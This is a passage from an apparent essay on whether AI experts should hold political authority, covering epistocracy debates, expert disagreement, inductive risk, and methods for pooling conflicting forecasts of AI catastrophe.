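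Gibbons accepts premise 1 for the sake of argument and denies premise 2. Voters also need to know basic political facts, such as who their senators are, what the candidates propose and how the government spends its budget. Experts do not dispute these facts, and anyone can look them up. They matter because a voter who doesn't know who passed a law may punish the wrong politician. A state could therefore test voters on basic facts alone and give more power to those who do well, which Gibbons calls minimal epistocracy. He leaves open whether it would lead to better government.

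This is a good reply on behalf of Brennan's voters, but it does little to support a panel of AI experts. Gibbons acknowledges that if all social science is too controversial to use, nobody can justify giving specialists power on the basis of their specialised knowledge. An examiner could easily write a test of basic facts about AI, such as which companies build the most advanced models and what the law requires of them, but Hinton and LeCun would both pass it.

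The economist Hédoin also answered Reiss in 2021. According to Van Bouwel's *Strengthening the epistemic case against epistocracy and for democracy*, Hédoin would give each claim in social science a degree of confidence and let governments rely only on claims that meet a minimum. Some claims would meet it, so social science would be only moderately controversial. Van Bouwel sides with Reiss and doubts that this reply refutes Reiss's argument, because Reiss already allows that a fully specified question may have a true answer.

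Hédoin's proposal is still an improvement on asking whether a claim is controversial, since nearly every claim is controversial to some degree. But setting the minimum is difficult. Suppose a government requires 95% confidence, and experts are 50% confident that a new model could help someone make a deadly virus. Neither the claim that the model is dangerous nor the claim that it is safe meets the requirement. The government then has to choose which claim needs proof, and that depends on how bad each mistake would be.

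Hédoin also considers the objection that epistocracy wastes knowledge by excluding people. Members of privileged groups may be unwilling or unable to engage with the problems of others, and *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* argues that excluding disadvantaged people would probably make this worse. Hédoin finds the objection inconclusive and thinks its strength depends on how controversial social science is. Van Bouwel takes it more seriously and describes a French muscular dystrophy association founded by parents of children with the disease. Scientists had told them that little could be done until the causes were understood. The parents insisted that much could be done to prolong and improve their children's lives, and they set up the association so that a board of parents directs the research and scientists advise. The parents knew which problems made their children's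 lives hard, even though they didn't know more about muscles than the scientists did.

Hédoin's later paper with Chirat, *Democracy, Epistocracy and Hybrid decision-making* (2024), includes uncertainty in a formal model of who should decide. The model gives every issue a score for "information specificity", which affects the costs of each way of deciding it. The score rises with the amount of information a competent decision-maker needs and with how technical that information is. It falls with uncertainty, meaning ignorance that no amount of study can remove, and is zero if the uncertainty is total. AI risk is highly technical, which raises its score, and highly uncertain, which lowers it. The model reflects a sensible idea, that being best at understanding information is no reason to prefer experts when nobody can get that information.

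### From economics to AI risk

Reiss's first premise is false for much AI research. Specialists agree on how developers train a model and usually on how it scored on a test. These are mostly feeble facts, because a result for one model may not hold for the next model or with different instructions. But a feeble fact can be enough for a narrow decision. If an auditor finds that a sandbox leaks, the company should repair it, even if nobody knows whether other sandboxes leak.

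It would be a very robust fact that AI will escape human control, and Reiss's argument is much stronger here. Values are a smaller part of the problem than in economics, since nearly everyone thinks extinction would be terrible and we can tell whether humanity has survived without relying on a disputed index. Disempowerment is harder to define, because people could disagree about whether a comfortable life under machine rule counts as disempowerment.

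Vague questions don't explain the disagreement either, since FRI's two groups answered the same question. Of the causes of disagreement in economics, the lack of shared standards of evidence best fits this case, because the two groups also disagreed about how far to trust theoretical arguments.

AI researchers lack a kind of evidence that economists have. When New Jersey raised its minimum wage, David Card and Alan Krueger could compare it with a neighbouring part of Pennsylvania that had not. Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate, thinks their study and later ones show that moderate increases do not cost jobs, while the economists David Neumark and William Wascher think the research clearly points to fewer jobs for low-skilled workers. Since economists still disagree after decades of such comparisons, AI researchers, who cannot compare our world with another, are unlikely to agree soon. Their forecasts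 of catastrophe also depend on how companies and governments will react, which is a question for social science.

Reiss's argument is therefore a reason to doubt anyone's estimate of the overall probability of catastrophe, but it gives a government little reason to doubt specialists who report that a model failed a particular test.

### Should the experts change their minds?

Philosophers are more interested in disagreements that persist after both sides share what they know than in those that end when one side learns something new. They call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at interpreting it. In *Disagreement*, a collection of essays by philosophers, Feldman and Warfield (2010) imagine an economist who expects interest rates to fall and learns that an equally well-informed and well-trained colleague expects them to rise.

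Conciliationists think an expert who disagrees with a colleague should move towards his view or suspend judgement. She could assume he made a mistake, but he could assume the same about her, and she knows that in general he is right as often as she is. If two peers started from the final medians of FRI's two groups, 0.12% and 20%, and averaged their estimates, both would end up at about 10%.

Other philosophers think that peers may sometimes hold firm. Thomas Kelly, a contributor to *Disagreement*, argues that what people may believe depends on all their evidence, not just on a peer's disagreement. If the economist has read the data correctly and her colleague has misread it, the data still support her. Adam Elga notes that because philosophers disagree about conciliation, anyone who followed the rule without exception would have to move away from it. He keeps a limited version that does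 not apply to disagreements about disagreement.

Whether disagreement undermines experts' claim to be believed depends partly on the uniqueness thesis, the view that a body of evidence justifies only one attitude towards any given claim. If the thesis is true and Hinton and LeCun have the same evidence, at least one of them has misjudged it. If the thesis is false, both might be reasonable, so their disagreement would not show that either judges evidence poorly.

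Experts are rarely exact peers, and FRI's participants had reasons to deny that they were. A sceptic might think that people who trust a long chain of theory have poor judgement, while a concerned participant might think the same of people who wait for a demonstration of something that could kill them. Each could then keep her view, but only if she had a reason to prefer her standard of evidence besides its leading to her conclusion. Past cases in which similar theoretical arguments proved right or wrong would provide such a reason.

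Unlike the experts, an outsider such as a senator has no expert judgement of her own to rely on. Even if Hinton and LeCun are each entitled to keep their own estimates, she can't accept both, and Hinton's confidence in his own reasoning doesn't give her a reason to prefer it to LeCun's.

### What an outsider can learn from a divided profession

*Facing Epistemic Authorities* (2021) argues that people should typically defer to experts without using their own reasons about the subject. That advice does not help a senator choose between two experts who disagree. Lane, in *Expert Disagreement and the Duty to Vote*, thinks outsiders should suspend judgement when a profession is deeply divided. He counts a 53–47 split as deep but not a 99–1 split, and leaves 70–30 open. He reasons that the experts' opinions roughly cancel out, and that the evidence must be inconclusive or very complicated, because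 otherwise the experts would probably agree. He concludes that a layperson who studied the evidence herself would be even less likely to get it right.

Suppose that 60 of 100 experts answer yes to a question and 40 answer no. Either 60% or 40% of them are right, depending on the true answer, so their average accuracy on this question can't be more than 60%, however brilliant they are. Such a split can make experts seem hardly better than a coin toss.

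This ceiling measures how much the experts agree, which doesn't show how much they know. Laypeople who split 60–40 have the same ceiling as experts who do, and a group who all believe the same myth has a ceiling of 100%. The calculation uses only the experts' answers, so it can't show whether anyone else would do better.

The majority can also be far more reliable than its average member. Suppose each expert is right 60% of the time on questions like this one, and their errors are independent. Someone who starts at even odds should multiply her odds on yes by 1.5 for every expert who says yes and divide them by 1.5 for every expert who says no. With 20 more votes for yes than for no, her odds rise to more than 3,000 to 1.

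But experts who attended the same universities and read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of n experts have the same variance, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average of their estimates is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the effective number of independent experts is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3. If each expert's forecast of when AI will match humans has a typical error of ten years, the average of 100 independent forecasts would have a typical error of one year, but with the correlation it would be about five and a half years. Adding more experts hardly helps, since the effective number can never exceed 1/0.3, or 3.33, so the average of four independent forecasts would typically be more accurate than the average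 of a thousand correlated ones.

Correlation also makes a vote weaker evidence. In the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model of correlated votes, a 60–40 split should move the outsider only from 50% to about 55%. Even if all 100 experts said yes, she should be only about 91% sure, whereas with independent errors she would be practically certain. So Lane is right that a small majority is very weak evidence for an outsider unless she knows that its members reached their views independently. Nobody has measured the correlation for opinions on AI risk, and 0.3 is only an illustration. Agreement between opponents probably deserves extra weight, because they are less likely to share errors. When Kokotajlo and his co-authors agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that the alignment problem is unsolved, that was better evidence than another open letter from either camp would have been.

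Yes-or-no questions can also make experts seem more divided, or more united, than they are. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and another at 20%. Both would probably answer no if asked whether AI will cause a catastrophe and yes if asked whether it could. Their estimates differ by a factor of ten, but both think the risk is real.

A disagreement about a number mainly undermines experts' claim to be believed about that number. An outsider who hears only two researchers' estimates, 2% and 20%, should not be confident in either, but she can reasonably believe that the risk is real and that catastrophe is not the most likely outcome. She can suspend judgement about whether a catastrophe will happen without giving it a 50% chance, and neither researcher puts it that high. LeCun's view that the risk is effectively zero is a different kind of disagreement, because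 it is about whether there is any danger at all. Most of FRI's sceptics were closer to disagreeing about the number, since their estimates were tiny but not zero.

### Doubt about experts does not make anyone else competent

Reiss moves quickly from experts' failures to the conclusion that society should not give them more power. An outsider who sees experts disagree may trust them less, but learns nothing about AI from the disagreement. If an expert's accuracy is 60% rather than the 90% people had assumed, she is still a better guide than someone who is right half the time. To show that she is no better a guide than other people, a critic has to compare her accuracy with theirs.

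Reiss cites studies that compare experts with non-experts. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong asked experts and novices to forecast the decisions people would make in conflicts, and neither group did much better than guessing. Reiss also relies on Tetlock's study of political forecasts. Brennan objects that the "laypeople" in that study were Berkeley undergraduates, who are hardly typical of the public. Reiss replies that this makes the comparison better, because students and experts have similar general ability, so any difference should come from specialised knowledge. His reply is fair, but it means the study shows only how specialists compare with clever generalists, and specialists could do no better than that group while still doing much better than the average voter.

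FRI's 2022 tournament supports the same conclusion, since the educated public did much worse than experts or superforecasters. This doesn't show that experts' estimates of extinction risk are accurate, but it gives no reason to think the public's are better.

Lane applies the same point to voters. In 2015 a poll asked 43 economists whether gradually raising the US minimum wage to $15 an hour would substantially reduce employment among low-wage workers. About 26% agreed, 24% disagreed and 38% were uncertain. A year later, Washington state voted on raising its minimum wage from $9.47 to $13.50. Lane argues that voters could not have had justified beliefs about the effects, so they could not have had a duty to vote well. Reiss instead uses disagreement among economists to argue for restraining experts.

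Disagreement among experts does make it harder to argue for giving them more power than they have now. *Against Epistocracy* objects that Brennan never explains why experts would avoid errors as damaging as those of voters, given how much social scientists disagree. According to *Political Epistemology Beyond Democratic Theory*, Jeffrey Friedman's book *Power Without Knowledge* similarly asks whether technocrats have the reliable knowledge they would need to solve problems, since they justify their power by that ability. If AI experts and the public were equally bad at judging a policy, neither could claim the right to decide it based on what they know, though the public might have that right for other reasons.

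### Healthy dissent and manufactured doubt

Experts can agree and still be wrong. Reiss lists several bad reasons for agreement, including a shared but mistaken theory, a fashionable method, and a field that attracts people who already hold the same beliefs. American psychiatrists once classified homosexuality as a mental disorder, a consensus that reflected the values of the time. Krugman admits that he and most other economists simply assumed a higher minimum wage would clearly reduce employment, until Card and Krueger's contrary findings led them to reexamine the question.

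Dissent is also useful before anyone knows who is right. Catherine Elgin, another contributor to *Disagreement*, suggests that continuing to accept a claim when peers disagree may be valuable enough to be rational. For example, if every AI researcher adopted the average estimate of the risk, fewer would work hard to prove that current methods are safe, or to demonstrate that they aren't.

Healthy disagreement should shrink as evidence comes in. In the same collection, Hilary Kornblith contrasts mathematics and science, where researchers often resolve their disputes, with philosophy, where they mostly don't. Disagreement about AI capabilities looks like ordinary science, since forecasters have changed their predictions as new models appeared. Disagreement about extinction looks more like philosophy, because FRI's two groups hardly changed their forecasts of catastrophe and expected the evidence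 due by 2030 to do little to resolve their dispute.

Some dissent exists only because somebody paid for it. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal memo that doubt was "our product". The industry could keep selling cigarettes without proving they were safe, as long as the public thought scientists were still arguing. Reiss's standard would make this tactic easier if any dissent were enough to make a fact controversial, and Gibbons points out that even the shape of the Earth would then be controversial. Counting independent opinions is a better defence. If a company pays 100 scientists to reach the same conclusion, the correlation between their errors is close to 1, and the formula gives an effective number of about one.

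Doubt about AI catastrophe does not look manufactured on the whole. Most of FRI's sceptics had no obvious stake in AI companies, and the foundation that paid them had recommended many of their opponents. But AI companies do have a motive to pay for doubt, and a rule that governments may act only once experts agree would reward them for it. The opposite rule has a similar weakness. Tegmark's proposal would ban superintelligence until experts agreed it was safe, so anyone who wanted to keep the ban would only need to pay a few experts to keep objecting.

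## If experts agreed, would they be entitled to decide?

Suppose that Hinton, LeCun and every other AI researcher agreed that a certain kind of model was too dangerous to build. Reiss's complaint about divided experts would no longer apply, and a government would have excellent reason to believe the researchers. But it would not follow that the researchers had the right to forbid anyone to build it. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) answers experts who claim such a right with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy".

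### Estlund's objection

Estlund says a state has authority over people when its commands can create moral duties for them, and acts legitimately when the process behind those commands makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce them. Knowledge alone provides neither authority nor legitimacy. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another source, and expertise may seem to provide one.

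Estlund divides the case for epistocracy into three claims: some political decisions are better than others, some people know better than others which decisions those are, and this knowledge gives them authority over everyone else. He rejects only the third. He thinks giving the right issues to the right experts would lead to better decisions, but he doubts that anyone could publicly justify which experts should get which issues.

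The justification has to be public because of Estlund's qualified acceptability requirement, under which nobody has authority over another person, or may legitimately coerce her, without a justification that all qualified points of view could accept. A qualified view can be mistaken, so even if the pope had a direct line to God, Estlund argues, a state could not justify coercing atheists by appealing to Catholic doctrine. Crazy and vicious views are not qualified, so a racist's objection to equal rights has no weight. But Estlund gives no complete account of which views are qualified.

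Someone can doubt that AI safety researchers are the right people to judge AI without being crazy or vicious. Cowen, for instance, would rather ask national security specialists. By Estlund's standard, that doubt defeats a claim to rule that rests only on the researchers' superior wisdom, even if the researchers are right about everything.

Reasonable people also doubt that majority rule leads to the best decisions, so the requirement might seem to rule out democracy too. Estlund replies that under majority rule, those who lose a vote submit to the majority only on that decision. When some citizens have extra votes, the rest are formally and permanently under their rule. That additional kind of rule needs its own justification, and without one, equal votes remain the default.

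The knowledgeable may also share a bias. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes. Estlund considers this probably the most formidable form of epistocracy, because hardly anyone denies that education helps people govern wisely. But suppose that the people who seek education are more racist than others, even after they graduate. Their extra votes could then make decisions worse, even though education had improved each of them. Estlund calls this the demographic objection. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people without degrees judge laws correctly 60% of the time. If a degree adds ten points but the prejudices common among graduates subtract 15, graduates will be right only 55% of the time.

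Brennan's favourite voting scheme corrects for demographic influences, but Estlund thinks no such correction would be enough, because officials can adjust only for features they can measure. The educated might still include too many people with a prejudice that no survey detects, or share a flaw that nobody has thought of. Estlund doesn't think critics have to prove that such a flaw exists to reject the scheme. For him, it is enough that a person can suspect one without being unreasonable, given how privileged groups have ruled in the past.

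Ingham and Wiens generalize this objection in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, arguing that a procedure that selects voters for their observed competence will often be biased. This could apply to AI experts. A panel chosen for skill at training large models would probably contain too many people who find the technology thrilling, and a panel of safety specialists would probably contain too many who already feared it.

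Estlund's requirement has many critics. Some see no principled way to separate qualified from unqualified views, as Viehoff (2016) notes in *Authority and Expertise*. Others, including Lippert-Rasmussen in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, question whether the argument rules out epistocracy at all. The line between qualified and unqualified views would matter a great deal in AI policy. Someone who thinks that no AI system could harm anybody is wrong, but it is unclear whether he is wrong enough to disqualify his view. If regulators could draw the line themselves, they could dismiss any critic as unreasonable.

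Estlund's objection also has much more force against a body that claims authority on the strength of its knowledge alone than against an agency of AI specialists that a legislature creates and can abolish. Such an agency gets its power from the legislature, so it does not have to claim that its members may rule because they know best. Estlund is not sure he would want to reject the greater power of elected legislators, appointed officials and judges. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy is a form of epistocracy, and one that avoids both the demographic objection and the objection that people disagree about who the experts are.

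### Brennan's right to competent government

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan agrees that expertise doesn't make anyone the boss, but argues that incompetent people should not be bosses. He imagines juries that convict a defendant without listening to the evidence, or because of a conspiracy theory, or because he is a Muslim. The defendant has no duty to accept such a verdict, and the state would wrong him by enforcing it, even if he were guilty.

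Brennan generalises this into a competence principle: the state may use force to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to change their prospects significantly, only if competent and reasonable people made the decision in a competent and reasonable way. Voters choose the rulers who make such decisions, so he concludes that universal suffrage is unjust. He discusses an exam that would keep badly misinformed people from voting.

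Brennan accepts Estlund's requirement and concedes that the exam would violate it. A woman who knows nothing about the candidates might vote well by following her clever sister, yet fail the exam. A reasonable person might also think that one candidate is so bad on civil liberties that voters don't need to understand economics in this election. Brennan therefore regards both democracy and epistocracy as unjust, but thinks epistocracy is less unjust and would probably produce better results.

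Brennan and Estlund are partly addressing different questions. Estlund wants to explain how democracy could be fully just, possibly under conditions that no existing country meets, while Brennan compares two flawed systems that a country could actually adopt. Even if Estlund is right that an exam wrongs the people who fail it, Brennan could be right that incompetent voters wrong everyone else more. Their claims are also compatible, since knowledge may not be enough to justify giving someone power even if ignorance is enough to justify withholding it. They do disagree about who may declare a fellow citizen incompetent, because Estlund thinks reasonable people could reject any such judgement.

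Brennan's competence principle could disqualify a legislator who has no idea what an AI model is, but it would not give her power to an AI expert. It also applies to individual decisions, so a generally competent body can violate it in a single case. Brennan imagines a doctor who prescribes a drug because a witch doctor saw its name in alphabet soup. The doctor has done wrong even if the drug turns out to be the right one. Nobody has a tested method for estimating the chance of extinction, so a panel that banned a technology because all its members guessed 20% might be making a similar mistake, and so might a panel that allowed it because they all guessed zero. A government still has to ban the technology or allow it, and Brennan's principle gives little guidance when nobody is competent to choose.

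### When citizens can't tell whom to follow

Viehoff tries to refute epistocracy without distinguishing between qualified and unqualified views. He asks how obeying an expert benefits the person who obeys. Suppose someone has a heart attack on a plane, and a doctor on board can't resuscitate the patient himself but tells another passenger what to do. She should obey because his authority compensates for her ignorance, giving her a better chance of saving a life than her own ideas would.

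This works only if she is better at recognising whom to obey than at treating a heart attack. Viehoff calls this the identifiability condition, and it is hard to meet when experts disagree. Suppose, for illustration, that a citizen relying on her own judgement answers yes-or-no questions about AI correctly 60% of the time. Two experts always contradict each other, and one is right 90% of the time, so the other is right only 10% of the time. If she picks the better expert with probability q, her chance of getting the right answer by following her pick is

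0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)

This is higher than 60% only if q is above 62.5%. If she can't tell the experts apart and picks one by tossing a coin, she will be right half the time, so she would do better to trust her own judgment, even though one of the two is excellent. If both experts were right 90% of the time and agreed, she could follow either.

Political authority also has to cover everyone in a state's territory, so most citizens must have reason to obey the same person. Viehoff calls this the convergence condition. If half of a country's citizens could reliably recognise only Hinton as a better judge than themselves, and the other half only LeCun, neither would have authority over the country.

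Disagreement weakens experts' claim to authority as well as their claim to be believed, because it makes the best expert harder to identify and divides the public between rivals. Agreement would remove much of this difficulty on scientific questions. Viehoff warns, though, that determined people can still undermine the public's ability to recognise scientific experts, and suggests that climate change denial may depend on this. He allows that a government's chief scientist might have limited authority. If citizens already have a democratically imposed duty to avoid spreading a disease, they should obey her when that is the best way to fulfil it.

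But Viehoff's main target is moral expertise, which agreement among scientists can't supply. A law requiring parents to send their children to school applies whatever the parents want for them, so whoever makes the law must weigh competing considerations. Someone with no medical training can see whether a doctor's patients recover, but they can check a supposed moral expert's record only against their own moral views. Citizens with different values will therefore pick different moral experts, even if computer scientists agree.

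People sometimes benefit from obeying an expert without knowing that she is one, as small children do when they obey their parents. Viehoff thinks it would be unwise to rely on this in politics. If citizens obeyed anyone who held a certain title, ambitious people would acquire the title without the expertise. Citizens who had never understood why the title mattered would not notice that it no longer indicated expertise. "AI safety expert" could easily become such a title, since anyone can use it.

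His argument leaves room for experts in public offices whose authority has another source, such as a democratic procedure or the need for common rules. Citizens who already have reason to obey the office are better off with a reliable person in it, even if they can't tell how reliable she is. But the people who design an office may also misjudge expertise, and they have to predict what kind the country will need for decades. A law that reserved the seats on an AI board for specialists in today's language models could leave the board without the expertise it needs if the field has moved to a different technique by 2040.

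### Citizens choose the aims, experts the means

In *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, Jeffrey attributes to the philosopher Thomas Christiano a version of the familiar division of labour in which all citizens help set society's aims and experts choose the means. This answers much of Viehoff's argument, because experts no longer need to be wiser than others about morality. It also answers part of Estlund's, because no citizen has to accept that someone else knows better what is worth wanting.

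Jeffrey would give experts more independence. In what she calls a limited epistocracy, an institution of specialists makes binding rules within its field, and its right to do so comes from its expertise, not from elected politicians. One of her examples is FEMA, the US disaster agency, whose powers take effect only after a president or governor declares an emergency. After Hurricane Katrina, people complained that the declaration had come too slowly and that FEMA's director, a presidential appointee, lacked experience. Jeffrey imagines merging FEMA with the National Weather Service, so that FEMA's powers would take effect automatically when the forecasters found that there was an emergency. The equivalent in AI policy would be a testing institute whose finding that a model had escaped control automatically triggered a shutdown.

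Jeffrey's proposal depends on choosing suitable fields. People can't agree on who has political wisdom, but she thinks they broadly agree on who is an expert in medicine or climate science, because those fields have standards for judging expertise that are independent of politics.

Some questions about AI risk have such standards. A computer security specialist either breaks out of a sandbox or fails to, and a colleague can repeat the attempt. Virologists can judge whether a set of instructions would produce a working virus. An institute that ruled on questions like these would somewhat resemble the forecasters in Jeffrey's example.

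Forecasts of human extinction have no such standards, because nobody can build a track record in them as the weather service does with hurricanes. Even if every AI researcher agreed tomorrow that the risk was 10%, they would still have no tested method for estimating it.

Jeffrey worries that even a good expert institution can shut people out. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in Liberia, a government team advised by technical experts issued health measures that many citizens refused to follow for cultural and religious reasons. These citizens had no evidence that their own remedies worked, so the government could dismiss their objections as unreasonable. Jeffrey also worries about who the experts are. In 2013, white men made up 51% of Americans employed in science and engineering, while black women and Hispanic women made up 2% each. An institution with that membership might overlook some groups'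 concerns, and outsiders might be unable to trace the bias.

Part of her solution is for the experts to give people several ways to comply, so that those with different values can choose differently. People must actually be able to take each option, so she rejects, for example, a rule requiring believers in traditional medicine to evacuate or pay a fine, since some could not pay.

A regulator could often do this with ordinary uses of AI. It might let a hospital choose between an advanced system with a doctor checking every recommendation and a simpler system without such checks. But it couldn't let each company decide, according to its own values, whether to build something that might kill everyone. Jeffrey's way of protecting dissenters is therefore hard to apply to the dangers that worry safety researchers most.

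### How much evidence should block a release?

The division of labour between citizens and experts also assumes that experts can choose the means without making value judgements. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that they can't. Evidence never makes a scientific claim certain, so scientists have to decide whether it is strong enough for them to accept the claim. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand better evidence that a medicine contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk.

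Suppose citizens have decided that companies may release any AI model that doesn't help amateurs make biological weapons. A government institute tests a new model on 40 volunteers, who attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a virus. Twenty can use the model and 20 have only a search engine. Six people in the first group succeed and three in the second. If the model made no difference, luck alone would put at least six of the nine successes in the first group about 23% of the time.

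Scientists commonly call a result significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. One scientist follows this convention and reports that the test found no significant evidence of danger. Another reports that the model may double an amateur's chance of success, because she thinks that missing a real danger could lead to a million deaths, while a false alarm would delay a product by a few months. The two scientists agree on every number, and the citizens' aim can't settle which report the government should act on, because it doesn't specify how sure anyone has to be.

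The citizens could try to restore the division by also setting a standard of proof. That would help, but the philosopher Heather Douglas has argued that these judgements arise throughout research, not just when a scientist announces a conclusion. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Regulators are more likely to overestimate the danger if pathologists count borderline cases as tumours, and to underestimate it if they don't.

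The institute has to make similar choices, such as whether to count a volunteer who almost finished the task as successful, whether to give the volunteers two days or two months, and whether to recruit biology students or complete beginners. Voters can't settle all of this in advance, and most of them wouldn't know these choices existed unless a specialist told them. The experts therefore end up deciding part of what the public wanted to decide for itself, even if they are honest and agree with one another.

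Some philosophers reply that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the claim that it is correct. He was right, but the advice is still useful. An official can disagree with the institute's judgement if she receives both success rates, the 23% figure, and the rule for borderline cases, but not if she receives only the word "safe".

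In *What Do Experts Know?*, Fileva is more concerned about values from outside the expert's field. She describes a cancer patient, Ana, whose oncologist recommends chemotherapy. It would reduce the chance that the cancer returns by 10%, but it would also keep Ana off work for several months and set back her career. The oncologist knows the medical risks and benefits, but he can't learn from medicine how much Ana should care about her work. The same treatment might suit a retired 75-year-old. Fileva argues that even if all oncologists recommended chemotherapy, they would not have an expert opinion on whether Ana should have it, all things considered.

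She makes an exception for advice that depends on a value judgement no reasonable person could reject, such as that a nearly painless injection without side effects is better than death. Most actual proposals about AI, such as a pause in development, are more like Ana's chemotherapy, because they have drawbacks that reasonable people weigh differently. Warnings about AI can still seem to fall under the exception, because almost everyone prefers survival to extinction.

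Fileva wants laypeople to press experts to keep to the facts, and to separate facts from values in their advice. She expects much apparent disagreement among experts to disappear as a result. Her evidence is a study by Victor Fuchs in which economists broadly agreed on factual questions but split almost evenly on value-laden ones. Douglas's rat-liver example suggests that the separation can never be complete. It would also remove less disagreement about AI than Fileva hopes, since FRI's sceptics and worriers gave very different answers to a question about what will happen, not about what would be good. Even so, separating facts from values would show a politician which parts of a recommendation she can reject without contradicting the science.

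### Values in the study of existential risk

In their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, both existential risk researchers, accused their own field of mixing facts and values. They consider it vital to study global catastrophes, but they object to the most influential way of doing so, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". They say it combines research on extinction with longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. This affects even the definition of an existential catastrophe. If the term covers anything that permanently prevents humanity from fulfilling its potential, it might include a world where people live contentedly for a million years without advanced technology, even though many people would be happy to live there.

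Cremer and Kemp argue that this outlook belongs to a powerful and unrepresentative minority, and that it is undemocratic for the study of a danger that faces everyone to depend on that minority's beliefs. They also fear that the outlook could make even extreme emergency measures seem justified if a catastrophe would prevent trillions of future lives. They want the field to separate the study of how extinction might happen from the ethics of extinction, become more diverse, and give the public a say in its policy recommendations.

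Defenders of existential risk research reply that people don't have to be longtermists to worry about extinction, because the possibility that AI will soon kill everyone now alive is reason enough to study it. This reply is convincing if the risk is anywhere near the 5% or 10% that the median AI researcher gives. It is weaker if the risk is one in a million, because the case for making it a top priority then depends much more on future generations. The reply also doesn't address the complaint about definitions, since many estimates include permanent disempowerment as well as death.

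Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative group can be right, but think it risky to rely on a single group's approach when so much is uncertain. Some defenders argue that majorities have failings too, which is one reason constitutions protect minorities, and that future people can't vote. The second point is a good reason for somebody to speak for future people, but not for leaving that role to one school of thought.

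Others in the field find the accusation of technocracy too vague to be useful and would rather critics said what is wrong with a policy. A policy that tempts officials to abuse their power needs a different remedy from one whose designers overlooked something that other people knew.

Another defence is that officials hear from so many specialists and interest groups that a researcher who wins their attention probably takes it from another specialist, not from the public. If she kept quiet, voters would gain no power. This is plausible for researchers who only give advice, but it would not justify letting an agency of researchers shut down a data centre on its own authority, because that would take a decision away from elected politicians.

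## How can policy be chosen when experts' estimates conflict?

Governments have to decide what to do about AI even if no expert has the right to decide for them, and the forecasts they receive may conflict. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report final median forecasts for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 of 20% in FRI's concerned group and 0.12% in its sceptical group. Suppose a minister hears these numbers from two advisers she trusts equally, and has to decide whether to impose a costly rule on AI companies.

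### Combining the two estimates

Combining several people's probabilities into one is known as pooling, and there is more than one way to do it. The simplest is the arithmetic mean:

(20% + 0.12%) / 2 = 10.06%, or about 10.1%

Another method uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20% becomes 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and 0.12% becomes about 0.0012. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

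√(0.25 × 0.0012) = 0.0173

Odds of 0.0173 convert to a probability of about 1.7% (0.0173/1.0173). Both methods use the same two opinions, but the first gives the minister a risk estimate six times as high as the second.

The methods differ most in how they treat very low estimates. If the sceptic lowered his estimate a hundredfold, to 0.0012%, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall to about 0.17%. If one adviser said exactly zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the other adviser thought, so anyone as confident as LeCun could veto the rule.

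*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay in an online forum, defends using the arithmetic mean when one expert is right and nobody can tell which, and adds that no single unreliable expert can move an average of many probabilities very far. One commenter offered a lottery as a counterexample. If nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten, the arithmetic mean is about one in 100, and anyone who trusted it would waste a lot of money on tickets. Another commenter noted that on the forecasting site Metaculus, averages based on odds have consistently beaten averages of probabilities on yes-or-no questions. This evidence is useful, but it covers only questions whose answers people eventually learned.

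In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg show when the geometric method does well. Two people start with the same beliefs about a coin and then watch different tosses. One sees 70 heads in 100 and the other sees 30 in 100, so together they have good evidence that the coin is roughly fair. If they average their beliefs arithmetically, they conclude that it is probably biased, either towards heads or towards tails. If they pool geometrically, they reach the beliefs of someone who had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses. This is the right conclusion, though with only half the confidence that 200 tosses would justify.

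FRI's two groups were in nearly the opposite position. They shared their evidence for eight weeks and still disagreed, mainly because they started from different assumptions. Geometric pooling would blend those assumptions, which, as Pettigrew and Weisberg note, a person might not want. The arithmetic mean fits the minister's situation better, because one adviser may be roughly right and she can't tell which, although both could be wrong.

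Another drawback of the geometric method is that its result can depend on how the possible answers are divided up. When a question has more than two possible answers, the pooled probabilities may not add up to 100%, so Pettigrew and Weisberg rescale them, and this makes the result sensitive to the division. Suppose the minister's staff split "no catastrophe" into futures with AI in charge and futures with humans in charge. The concerned adviser gives these 70% and 10%, and the sceptic gives them 10% and 89.88%. Neither has changed his estimate of the risk of catastrophe, but the pooled risk rises from 1.7% to 2.7%.

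The choice of how to average estimates has affected published figures for AI risk. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated a risk of about 1.6% from out-of-control AI and argued that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. In the forum discussion of the paper, one participant defended geometric means as a default but accepted that there was also a reasonable argument for simple means.

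### When is a rule worth its cost?

The minister doesn't need to know the exact risk, only whether it is high enough to justify the rule. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe without the rule, c the cost of the rule, r the fraction by which it cuts the risk, and L the loss if the catastrophe happens. The rule prevents an expected loss of p × r × L, so it pays when

p > c / (rL)

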